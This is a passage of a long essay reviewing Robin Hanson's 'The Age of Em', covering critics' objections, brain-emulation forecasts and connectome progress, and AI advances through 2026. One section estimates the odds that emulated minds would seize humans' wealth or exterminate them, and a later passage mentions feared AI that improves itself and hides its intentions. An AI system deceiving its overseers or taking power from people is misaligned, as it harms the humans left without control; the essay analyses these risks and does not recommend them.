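The point about breaks is weaker because Hanson expected spurs to do most of the work. According to a passage Alexander quotes from the book, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest, so someone who works for an hour needs a six-minute break. A spur who starts rested and ends after an hour needs none. The argument is stronger for jobs that need judgement or cooperation over a long time. Hanson defended only the early em era and offered no assurance about the long run.

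### Could simpler software replace them?

Other readers thought em workers would lose their jobs to programs with no human traits. One wrote in the comments on Hanson's post that emulating a Go champion would always take orders of magnitude more computing than running a program that plays equally well. Similarly, a self-driving car could run an emulation of a chauffeur, but ordinary software would need much less computing.

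Another reader replied that the core of a task is only a small part of it. Fred Brooks, who wrote a classic book on managing software projects, estimated that making a program robust takes three times as much work as getting it to work at all, and that integrating it into a larger system triples the work again. A program that performs the central step of a job may therefore be far from replacing the worker.

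In *Can Human-Like Software Win?* (2017), Hanson took up the general question of whether human-like software can compete with other software. Human minds have so far run on biological hardware, which changes slowly, while other software has run on rapidly improving computers. He wrote that once both run on the same machines, only the quality of the software matters. People have spent decades fitting ordinary software to computers, but human minds are a better fit for language, firms, law and government.

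He also polled his Twitter followers, and only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds people write now. Most who expected it to lose thought some entirely new kind would win. Hanson found this odd because the usual complaints about human minds, such as bias and unreliable memory, would favour familiar software just as much, and a new kind would start with less investment behind it.

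The poll provides little evidence about which software would be more productive, and the argument compares whole categories of software. An employer only has to find a program that is cheaper for one job. Ems could remain the best general workers and still lose one occupation after another. If that happened during the em era, it would change the forecast society by shrinking the range of em jobs. If it happened before ems arrived, there would be little demand for them, and the objection would be about which technology comes first.

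### Docile workers

Caplan accepted the premise for the sake of argument but criticized Hanson's forecast of the society that would follow. He asked why firms would not choose the most robot-like people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", if only a tiny, hand-picked group were worth copying. If they did, most of Hanson's details would be wrong, because he reasons from ordinary people to ems.

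Hanson replied that workers have always varied in how hard they work and how submissive they are. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today.

In July, Caplan (2016) explained why he also expected most ems to be slaves. Most humans would not regard ems as human, and ems would not be legally human either. Humans would decide whom to copy and under what conditions, and nothing would stop them from choosing slavery. Caplan thought people would treat ems more like video game characters than like mammals. Docile slaves would also be the most profitable, because their owners would not need to spend anything on frightening them.

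In response, Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and reported in *The Future of Slavery* that owners used close control and frequent pain for simple work such as rowing or picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs usually had more say in how they did them, and some could earn money and buy their freedom. He expected most em jobs to be complex, and thought debt would give investors nearly everything that ownership could.

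Hanson also wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen objected that parts of the review were wrong. The figure for the South is much too low, since slaves made up about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860. They were still a minority there, but slavery was much more competitive than it would seem from Hanson's figure.

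Caplan was not persuaded by studies of worker motivation, because the workers in them could quit. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and quickly produced a bomb under threat of death. He added that owners of human slaves had often punished people for missing targets they could not reach, whereas an owner with many copies of one em would know exactly what to demand. His point about what owners would know is a good one for routine work. The bomb is weaker evidence, because American scientists had built one four years earlier without such threats.

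Hanson had hoped that the first ems would be free because they would be volunteers, but he conceded that this might not last. If the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every slave job. The outcome therefore depends on the law and on whether slaves produce more than free workers. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson argued that owners would put docility first only if rebellions were common and costly, in which case either the rebellions or the extreme docility would put slaves at a disadvantage against free workers. But he judged docility by today's most productive workers, who are free and may be a poor guide to who would produce most under coercion.

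The two also tried to measure how much of the book depends on this. Caplan checked claims on five random pages from three of its six parts and judged 80% of them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reviewed the 23 quotations Caplan had picked and set aside four as misreadings or matters that could not be scored. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%, and six of those disagreements came from his view that ems would be like robots. Without that view, he would have disagreed with about a third of the 19.

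These percentages are very rough because they rest on only 19 claims, which Caplan chose himself. Hanson gave a more useful answer in *My Questions For Bryan* by naming forecasts that hardly depend on personality, including low wages, rapid growth, large cities, short-lived spurs and cheap training. All of these follow from copying and speed, and most would hold equally well if ems were docile. Caplan's objection is stronger against the chapters on love, religion, politics and friendship.

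### Danger to humans

Hanson had called it a reasonable hope that ems would leave humans alive and in possession of their wealth. Caplan pointed out that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of taking everything from humans, he calculated, the chance per human year would be around 40%. This is an objection to the forecast society, and the formula behind it is

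1 − 0.995^g

where g is the number of em generations in a year. To get 40%, g has to be about 100. A typical em lives through a thousand subjective years in a clock year, so each generation would last only ten. With 25-year generations there are 40 in a year and the risk is 18%. With Hanson's century-long careers as the unit, there are ten and the risk is 5%.

The formula also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of what happened in earlier ones. If shared courts and banks either protect humans or fail at the start, most of the risk comes early and does not build up over generations. But Caplan expected the risk to rise, because ems would soon develop a separate identity and have fewer ties to humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing.

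Hanson did not address the calculation in his reply, so Caplan asked again whether it was wrong, and if so why. Their views were closer than this exchange suggests. After a public debate in October, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

Caplan did not expect this disaster. It follows only if ems are like humans, and he thought docile ems would pose no serious threat. He hoped the em era would come, though he thought it astronomically unlikely.

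### Good news or bad?

Caplan objected to the book's tone. He said it describes humans as sidelined and dominated, even though they become fabulously rich in Hanson's scenario, and makes the lives of ems who work for bare subsistence sound pleasant. For example, Hanson reassures readers that nearly all animals and most humans in history lived at subsistence level. Caplan asked whether hearing that about a child's future would make a middle-class parent feel better.

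Hanson answered that calling a fact worth remembering is not the same as telling people not to worry, and that it was not his job to make readers like the em world. Caplan accused him of retreating to neutral description whenever someone challenged his favourable picture of that world, then resuming his advocacy a few days later. The accusation has some merit, because the book's opening summary ends by saying that to most ems "it seems good to be an em". Hanson means this as a prediction about how ems will feel, but it is hard to read it as only a prediction.

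Alexander's more basic objection was that the ems' contentment does not show that their world is a good one, since employers would select ems who enjoy working all the time. People in *Brave New World* are also content, and that does not make their world good. Hanson replied that we already admire many workaholics and should be able to see value in ems who resemble them. His reply covers ems who are like today's workaholics, but not the altered ems Alexander feared.

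McCluskey thought the word "subsistence" hid an important difference. He asked whether wages would be 50% above the cost of living or 1% above it, and read Hanson as hinting at 50%. An em needs to save roughly one subjective year's running costs to retire. She could do that in about two years with a 50% margin, but with a 1% margin, and before any return on her savings, it would take her whole career.

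## 2007 to 2026: Forecasts of brain emulation and the progress made

Hanson met experts in brain scanning and computational neuroscience at the workshop that led to the 2008 roadmap. Alexander overlooked this when he complained that Hanson had not asked neuroscientists about emulation. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much storage and computing power a computer would need to run an em, then extended past trends to project when somebody could afford such a computer.

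### How much detail an em might need

What brain emulation requires depends on how finely the model has to copy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels. At level 1, programmers write software that does the job of each part of the mind, as in classic AI, and leave out the neurons. At level 11, they simulate quantum interactions between molecules. Coarse models need little computing but a deep understanding of how the brain works, which emulation is supposed to make unnecessary. Fine models follow simpler rules but need vastly more computing.

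In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought an em would need a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first ems might need parts of levels 8 or 9. The table gives some of the roadmap's estimates for emulating one human brain in real time. The dates are the earliest years when $1 million would buy enough processing power, according to a fast and a slow extrapolation of computing prices.

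| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Fast trend | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
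| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

At level 5, the model divides the brain's cells into 10^15 small compartments. Each compartment needs about 1,000 operations per time step, and there are 10,000 steps a second, so the model needs 10^22 operations a second, 10,000 times as many as at level 4. On the fast trend, computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, so level 5 comes about 15 years after level 4. On the slow trend, tenfold growth takes 6.4 years, and the delay is about 26 years.

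A billion-dollar project can buy a thousand times as much computing as a million-dollar one, which brings the dates forward by 11 years on the fast trend and 19 on the slow one. It could reach level 5 between 2022 and 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. But Hanson's forecast requires cheap ems. An em that needs a billion-dollar computer would cost too much to replace a contract lawyer, and on the slow trend a million-dollar em would not be possible until 2068.

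The workshop participants also agreed that a scanner would have to distinguish details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. At that resolution, a human brain contains about 10^21 points. In Sandberg and Bostrom's scenario, 1,000 machines would cut the brain into thin slices over three and a half years. Then 1,000 electron microscopes, each with 1,000 beams, could photograph the slices in less than four years if only a tenth of the tissue needed the highest resolution. No such microscope existed, but they thought one might within ten years.

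They did not estimate when neuroscientists would be able to infer from a scan how each cell behaves. They considered the technologies that only emulation requires the hardest to forecast, because few people work on them and there is little commercial demand for them.

### Sandberg's distribution of dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include this uncertainty by generating 100,000 possible futures at random. In each, an em arrives when the last of three technologies is ready:

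T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The model draws the following inputs for each future:

- the level of detail an em needs, centred on level 5, with a standard deviation of one level;
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a path for computing prices, fitted to past data, in which progress eventually levels off;
- a starting date for large-scale scanning research, at some point in the next 30 years;
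- the time needed to develop the scanner, averaging about ten years;
- the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

In one such future, research might start in 2025, producing a scanner in 2037 and good cell models in 2055. If the project could afford its computer by 2050, the first em would arrive in 2055.

The median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures leave out the fifth of the futures in which computers never became good enough. Sandberg also assumed that the problem of interpreting scans can be solved, and he warned that the results were largely a combination of his own guesses.

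Computing arrived last in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The order affects how suddenly the economy would change. If computing comes last, emulations of smaller animals give plenty of warning, and a million dollars buys at most one em at first. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be so cheap that the same money buys thousands of ems, or very fast ones. By then, society might have dismissed the field after seeing no progress for decades.

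Hanson objected to the idea that computing prices would level off. In *Computing cost floor soon*, he discussed an earlier version of the model, which used older price data and had a median of 2059. He found it "crazy implausible" that artificial computing would stop getting cheaper while it still cost far more than brains, which evolution had hardly optimized. This is a reasonable criticism of the futures in which ems never arrive. But when Sandberg fitted the newer data with a curve that never levels off, the median moved to 2115. Such a curve follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

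Most of these dates fit Hanson's rough guess of a century, so he and his critics disagreed much more about when hand-built AI would arrive than about when brain emulation would.

### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of mouse

To map a brain's wiring, neuroscientists preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The roadmap described a project that would have to search 10 cubic millimetres of visual cortex for a few dozen neurons. Photographing all that tissue in full detail would have taken the best machine of 2008 about 200 years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports that current projects aim to map blocks of that size.

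*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. In September 2026 a consortium published a map of a male fly that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, this map is the first to connect a fly's brain and nerve cord through an intact neck, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date.

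| Brain or sample | Neurons | Synapses | Neurons compared with a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (1986) | 300 | about 10,000 | 1 in 330 million |
| Female fly brain (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million | 1 in 700,000 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (2025) | about 120,000 | 523 million | 1 in 830,000 |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,700 | – | 1 in 600,000 |
| Whole mouse brain (no map yet) | about 70 million | about 10^12 | 1 in 1,400 |
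| Human brain (no map yet) | about 10^11 | about 10^15 | – |

The mouse sample contains nearly ten times as many synapses as the female fly map, but it makes up only 0.2% of a mouse brain. People have corrected only a small fraction of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, and people had fully checked 104 of them. A human brain is about 1.4 million times larger than this sample.

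Mapping a whole mouse brain would still cost billions of dollars, according to a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which Schons cites in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Photographing the brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Correcting the traces of its neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 a neuron. A human brain has roughly 2,800 times the volume, so photographing it within five years at the same rate would take 56,000 microscopes. Even if only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution, it would take 5,600, more than five times as many as the roadmap proposed.

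Electron microscopes also reveal little about which molecules are where. Expansion microscopy may help. Technicians swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and coloured labels show particular proteins. At the 2023 Foresight Institute workshop, David Dalrymple presented a plan for uploading that assumed human-level AI was ten years away. He rejected electron microscopy with the usual stains and suggested using expansion microscopy to learn about the receptors at synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues think expansion microscopy may also be cheaper to scale up to mammals.

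### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other. Suppose neuron A makes ten synapses onto neuron B, and B fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. A signal from A makes B fire if each synapse raises the voltage by one millivolt, but not if each raises it by half a millivolt. The diagram shows ten synapses in both cases. It also omits other properties, such as the delay at each synapse and the types of ion channel in each cell.

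The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work, but forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. The volunteers of the OpenWorm project have been building a simulated worm since 2011. It can crawl, but it can't yet learn or do everything a real worm does. Biologists have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the volunteers have to estimate others from related channels in other animals.

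The worm's neurons also communicate outside the wiring, by releasing small proteins that drift to other cells. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of such a protein with a receptor. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, testing 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some had bypassed the synapses.

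This counts somewhat against Hanson's claim that emulation needs only good models of the brain's small parts. He may be right that such models exist, but neuroscientists have been slow to find them even for a worm with 300 neurons. Part of the difficulty is that the worm's neurons are tiny and hard to measure, and it bends constantly while researchers try to track them. The field is also small, with Zanichelli and colleagues estimating that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

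Recording every neuron in a living animal would supply much of the missing information. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once and individually. Researchers have recorded about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish, mostly too slowly to detect single spikes. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Living tissue limits how far recording can go, whereas researchers can spend years imaging a preserved slice. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning in small animals how to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then applying those rules to mammals. Emulating a person would probably depend on this step, and nobody knows how well rules learned from flies and fish would work for a human brain.

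Researchers also disagree about which cells matter. At the 2023 workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet objected that earlier speakers had ignored glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. He said they make up 80% of the cells in the cortex and contribute to its computation, and that researchers lack good models of what they do.

### Simulated flies

Better results have come from flies. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains a 2024 model of the whole fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. It gives every neuron the same properties, and each neuron adds up its inputs until it reaches a threshold and fires. The input to neuron i is roughly

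input = w · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i (negative if j inhibits i), and sⱼ is 1 if j has just fired and 0 otherwise. The strength of a synapse, w, is a single number for the whole brain, which the researchers adjusted by trial and error. This very crude model still predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

We can learn more from a fly's wiring diagram than we would expect from the worm, but there is reason to expect less from a human one. Mineault points out that wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what their circuits do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning.

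In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a simulation of the female fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) puts the accuracy of its behaviour at 91%. That figure is hard to interpret because, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, the field has no standard way of testing an emulation. The simulated fly can't form memories because the model's synapses don't change with experience.

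After the male fly map came out in September, people posted videos of its simulated brain playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. "We have not uploaded flies," Mineault wrote. He examined the demonstrations whose code had been published and found that most did not show a complete loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one demonstration, a fly playing a rhythm game, said it had learned a single track and could not play others. In other projects, the performance came mainly from a flexible program trained on top of the wiring.

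The roadmap's definitions can be used to distinguish these simulations from the emulation of an individual. A species-generic emulation behaves and learns as any member of the species would, while an individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning its brain, then checking whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to.

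A fly model that sets connection strengths by counting synapses could pass that test only if the training had changed the number of synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the part of the brain a fly needs for learning smells is also one of the parts that vary most between flies. Getting a model of a typical fly to walk is therefore weak evidence that we could preserve what one fly has learned. The 1986 worm map could not have supported an emulation of an individual worm, because White and colleagues combined images of five worms.

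At the 2023 workshop, one group proposed to find the simplest set of neurons that holds a memory, upload it, and check that the memory had survived. The other participants voted the project second-best, and it received $2,000 towards a detailed plan. Such an experiment would test Hanson's scenario more directly than a simulated fly walking does, because his emulated contract lawyer is useful only if it remembers the law.

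Researchers have built detailed models of small pieces of mouse cortex, but software inferred most of the wiring from general patterns. In 2005, the Blue Brain Project set out to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union included related goals in its Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion for a decade. These projects produced useful tools and data, but no emulation of a rodent brain.

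### Is there enough computing power?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple real-time model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations a second and 1–2 terabytes of memory. One of the best AI chips of 2025 could do the calculations, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven chips. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human. At that ratio, a human brain model would need 10^17 operations a second and 1,000–2,000 terabytes of memory, or about 3,500 to 7,000 chips. These requirements are much lower than the roadmap's estimate for level 4. Researchers have already run highly simplified simulations approaching human scale on large clusters.

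The roadmap's slow trend put a billion-dollar machine for level 4 in about 2023, which looks about right. The fast trend, which put a million-dollar machine in 2019, was much too optimistic, since thousands of advanced chips cost far more than a million dollars. Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a harder problem than memory, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the connections between chips are now the main hardware limits on emulating mammal brains.

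If an em needs level 5, the roadmap's estimate is about 10^11 operations a second for each neuron, at least 25,000 times the mouse estimate of at most 4 million. Whether computers are already fast enough therefore depends on how much of a cell's inner detail matters, which work on the worm has not settled.

In most of the futures Sandberg modelled, computing was the last requirement for brain emulation to be met. The evidence since then points more towards neuroscience being last. According to the overview of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. If that remains true, chips will keep getting cheaper while neuroscientists work on the cell models, so a successful emulation could lead to large numbers of ems very quickly.

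### AI as a tool for emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map, adjusted for inflation, to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. They credit faster microscopes and AI that traces neurons automatically.

People still do much of the work, however. Correcting the female fly map took 33 person-years, according to Mineault, and the male map took 44, according to MRC LMB. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour for each neuron in either map. At that rate, a mouse brain would take more than 18,000 person-years and a human brain 26 million. These estimates may be too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fly's.

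The newest tools may be able to do more than the two fly projects suggest, since both took years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have reduced the most important tracing errors at least tenfold, and that correcting a sample should now cost about as much as photographing it. If this also held for a whole mouse brain, the cost would fall from over $7 billion to around $500 million. So far they consider this feasible for samples of about a cubic millimetre.

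AI may also help with the cell models. Dalrymple's plan included using AI to fill in values that nobody had measured. At the same workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome argued that transformers, the type of program behind current language models, could learn the structure of the brain as they had learned the structure of language, and that people might upload a human brain within five years.

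Hanson expected emulations to come first and then help to design AI, whereas AI is now helping to build emulations. This alone does not refute his forecast, since a program that traces neurons is far from human level in other ways, and Hanson never denied that software would improve. But his forecast depends on emulation advancing quickly while AI advances slowly, which is less plausible if one of emulation's main bottlenecks is a problem in machine vision. If AI also has to work out how cells behave from incomplete data, the best chance of an early emulation may depend on AI that is already close to human level.

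Brain mapping may eventually help AI in turn. MRC LMB expects that maps of mouse and human brains will probably encourage brain-inspired AI, an outcome that writers at MIRI and FHI had feared.

### Current estimates of dates and cost

The best prospects are for small animals. The overview of the 2025 report suggests that researchers could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, "potentially within the decade" and for a few hundred million dollars at most. That seems optimistic given the history of attempts to emulate the worm, although the tools for recording and stimulating neurons are far better than when OpenWorm began.

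The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes such a simulation as "likely a few decades away", which is close to Sandberg's median of 2064 and to the roadmap's conclusion. McIntyre's five-year forecast ends in 2028 and looks very unlikely to come true. He thought scanning every synapse in a human brain could take a year and cost less than $100 million, or about $70 per cubic millimetre. The Wellcome estimate for a mouse works out at $400,000–600,000 per cubic millimetre for photography alone.

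At $100 a neuron, mapping one human brain would cost about $10 trillion. To reduce that to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall by a further factor of 10,000, to one cent. Between the worm map of 1986 and the zebrafish projects of about 2025, it fell by a factor of 165, or roughly tenfold every 18 years. At that average pace, mapping a human brain would not cost as little as $1 billion until the 2090s. Better AI could bring that date forward by decades, but neuroscientists would still need the cell models to emulate a person from the map.

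## 2017 to 2026: Advances in machine learning and Hanson's later position

By most estimates a human brain emulation is still decades away, so whether emulation comes first now depends mainly on how long hand-built AI will take. In his 2016 post on the length of the em era, Hanson wrote that the date of the first ems was not central to his book. He expected ems to come before human-level AI even if they took many centuries. He knew that recent progress had convinced some people that ordinary AI would reach human level "within a decade or two", or between 2026 and 2036. But he remembered earlier demonstrations that had been just as impressive for their time, and he expected this excitement to pass too.

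### One boom among several

An earlier boom drew Hanson into AI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls reading press reports in the early 1980s that AI was about to transform the economy. He believed them, and in 1984 he left Chicago to join the field in Silicon Valley. He counts a burst of excitement roughly every thirty years, in the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s and 90s, and the 2010s, and he thought the latest had already peaked.

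In September 2019 Hanson explained to AI Impacts why the boom in machine learning had not changed his mind. He said the main evidence in each AI boom was demonstrations of things computers could not do before. In the 1960s people thought that a machine that could play chess could do anything. He expected newcomers to make the same mistake about AlphaGo, whereas someone with long experience could list the simplifying assumptions that make Go easier than real work. He said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought human-level AI was close. He still estimated that it was at least a century away.

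He also estimated rough odds from the history of AI booms. He told the Future of Life Institute that if people have forecast imminent AI five times, the chance that they are right this time is maybe no more than one in five, which could still be enough to deserve attention. He gave a one in a thousand chance that UFOs are aliens, and thought very fast AI progress was more likely than that, but wasn't sure how much more.

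Counting booms is a sensible way to start, but it gives the same odds for a boom that will fail as for one that will succeed. Telling them apart requires measuring progress. As evidence, Hanson wanted examples of single, large innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance, and a record of how much work machines had taken over in the United States. He also wanted futurists to spend time on each scenario roughly in proportion to its probability, which he thought would mean more work on ems and much less on the risks of AI.

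### Hanson after ChatGPT

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Hanson (2023) responded in *AI risk, again* to people who said that such a system might have killed everyone. He wrote that the new chatbots were especially unlike the systems those people feared, which were broadly capable agents that improve themselves and hide their intentions. He also expected the next great economic transition to last about a decade, and thought ordinary testing would reveal any problems in that time. His description fit the chatbots of early 2023, but it fits AI less well now that companies use language models as agents that carry out long projects with little supervision.

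Hanson based his next argument about timing on falling birth rates. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, an Overcoming Bias post that seems to date from 2023 or 2024, he assumed that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. He expected the population to peak in about thirty years and then shrink, along with the economy. He asked how much more innovation would occur before it nearly stopped.

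Take two economies of the same size. One doubles every D years, and the other halves every H years. If both start out producing one unit a year, the shrinking economy produces H/ln 2 units over all future time. The growing one produces (D/ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1) units in T years. Setting the two equal gives

T = D · log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson used a doubling time of 23.9 years, the average since 1980. If the shrinking economy halves every 60 years, the decline adds about 43 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, for a total of 73 including the 30 years before the decline. The total is 58 if the economy halves every 30 years, and 92 if it halves every 120. Afterwards he expected innovation to pause, plausibly for many centuries, until well after birth rates had recovered. He wrote that it would be "quite a challenge" to achieve human-level AI before then.

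That is less pessimistic than his earlier estimate of two to four centuries, which would make the deadline almost impossible to meet. It still puts ems before human-level AI, but Hanson had expected ems within roughly a century, so both might arrive after the deadline. The new doubling time would also shorten his estimate of the em era by more than a third. In 2016 he had counted the remaining 150 years of AI research as ten doublings of 15 years each. At 23.9 years each, there are about six.

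Hanson acknowledged that cheap human-level AI would keep the economy growing while the population fell. He did not allow for AI that is below human level but still does part of the research. Such AI would weaken the link between population and innovation well before the deadline. One reader similarly argued that a much smaller population could innovate more than today's if institutions supported innovators better.

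Hanson discussed the same range of sixty to ninety years on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution and compared ems with language models. The discussion also covered the claims that chess and routine benchmarks poorly predict AI's performance in the economy, and that automation grows steadily even while computing power grows exponentially.

Hanson has continued to speak about both brain emulation and AI. Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models* is an interview connected with MindFest 2025, a two-day event on sentience and AI. In 2026 he gave a talk at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico under the full title of his 2016 book. He does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the emulation-first premise or said that he now expects hand-built AI to come first. At least one reader thinks he should, and commented under the 2016 post that it had "aged badly".

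### What AI could do by late 2026

Skill at a single game is weaker evidence of how close hand-built AI is to human level than performance across many kinds of paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and recorded how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

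Hanson estimated the date of human-level AI by extending past progress in a straight line. Applied to this index, that method gives a rise of about three percentage points a month, reaching 100% after another 20 months, in mid-2028. That date deserves little trust, because it is based on only two data points and the remaining projects are probably the hardest. The index also leaves out physical work, and most of what an employee does is less self-contained than a freelance project. But the result is hard to dismiss as just another demonstration, because the index measures work that people paid for.

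AI has advanced even further in mathematics. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method. That month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. In reasoning quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he imagined sending the previous few weeks' news back twenty years. He concluded that his younger self would have recognised the start of a Singularity, a runaway advance in machine intelligence, though he called it "wildly unevenly distributed" because he still had to unload the dishwasher.

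Hanson complained that during earlier booms people judged each demonstration against what computers could do at the time. Aaronson avoids this problem by judging the news of 2026 by the standards of 2006, but his test still relies on one person's memory of what would have impressed him then.

Hanson had also relied on the opinions of experienced researchers, which can change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents were not good enough and would take another decade to get working. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". His remark was about one profession, and 80,000 Hours leaves open whether 2026 is only another part of the cycle. Still, Hanson would now have less reason to be surprised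 by experienced people who think the field is close to human-level AI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote in November that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander, one of Hanson's main critics in 2016, gave a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. That is a lower standard than matching humans at everything. Still, his 75% date is earlier than most of the dates in Sandberg's simulation, where three-quarters of the runs that produced ems had the first ones arrive after 2053. Hanson's post about the innovation pause is at the late end of the range of forecasts.

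### The record on jobs and productivity

Much less has changed by Hanson's preferred measure. Smith (2026) wrote in September that human labour was "alive and well" in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*. He reported that almost everyone he knew in San Francisco's technology industry believed AI's main economic effect was to displace workers, but most had no concrete argument for this.

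The economist Jason Furman has written about both sides of this puzzle. He used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, whose staff of about 35 advise the president. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did in his time. He had told a journalist that, if he had to choose, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take today's AI systems over 20 of the staff. Eight days after that post, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, he described the signs of productivity gains across the economy as "debatable and not large" and estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%.

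If Furman is right about both, AI can already do a good deal of skilled work that employers have not given it. Some readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten described uneven changes. A technical lead at a software company wrote that some jobs that used to take a week now take a one-hour meeting and two hours of supervised AI work. An office worker at a state agency replied that nothing there had changed in 18 months.

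An advantage of Hanson's yardstick is that a good demonstration alone doesn't change the result. But it lags behind technical progress, because organisations take years to rearrange their work around a new technology. We would therefore expect small gains in 2026 if AI were a century from human level, and might also expect them if it were ten years away. The yardstick is more useful for judging his forecasts about the economy than for judging which route will come first.

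### Is a trained network "the usual AI"?

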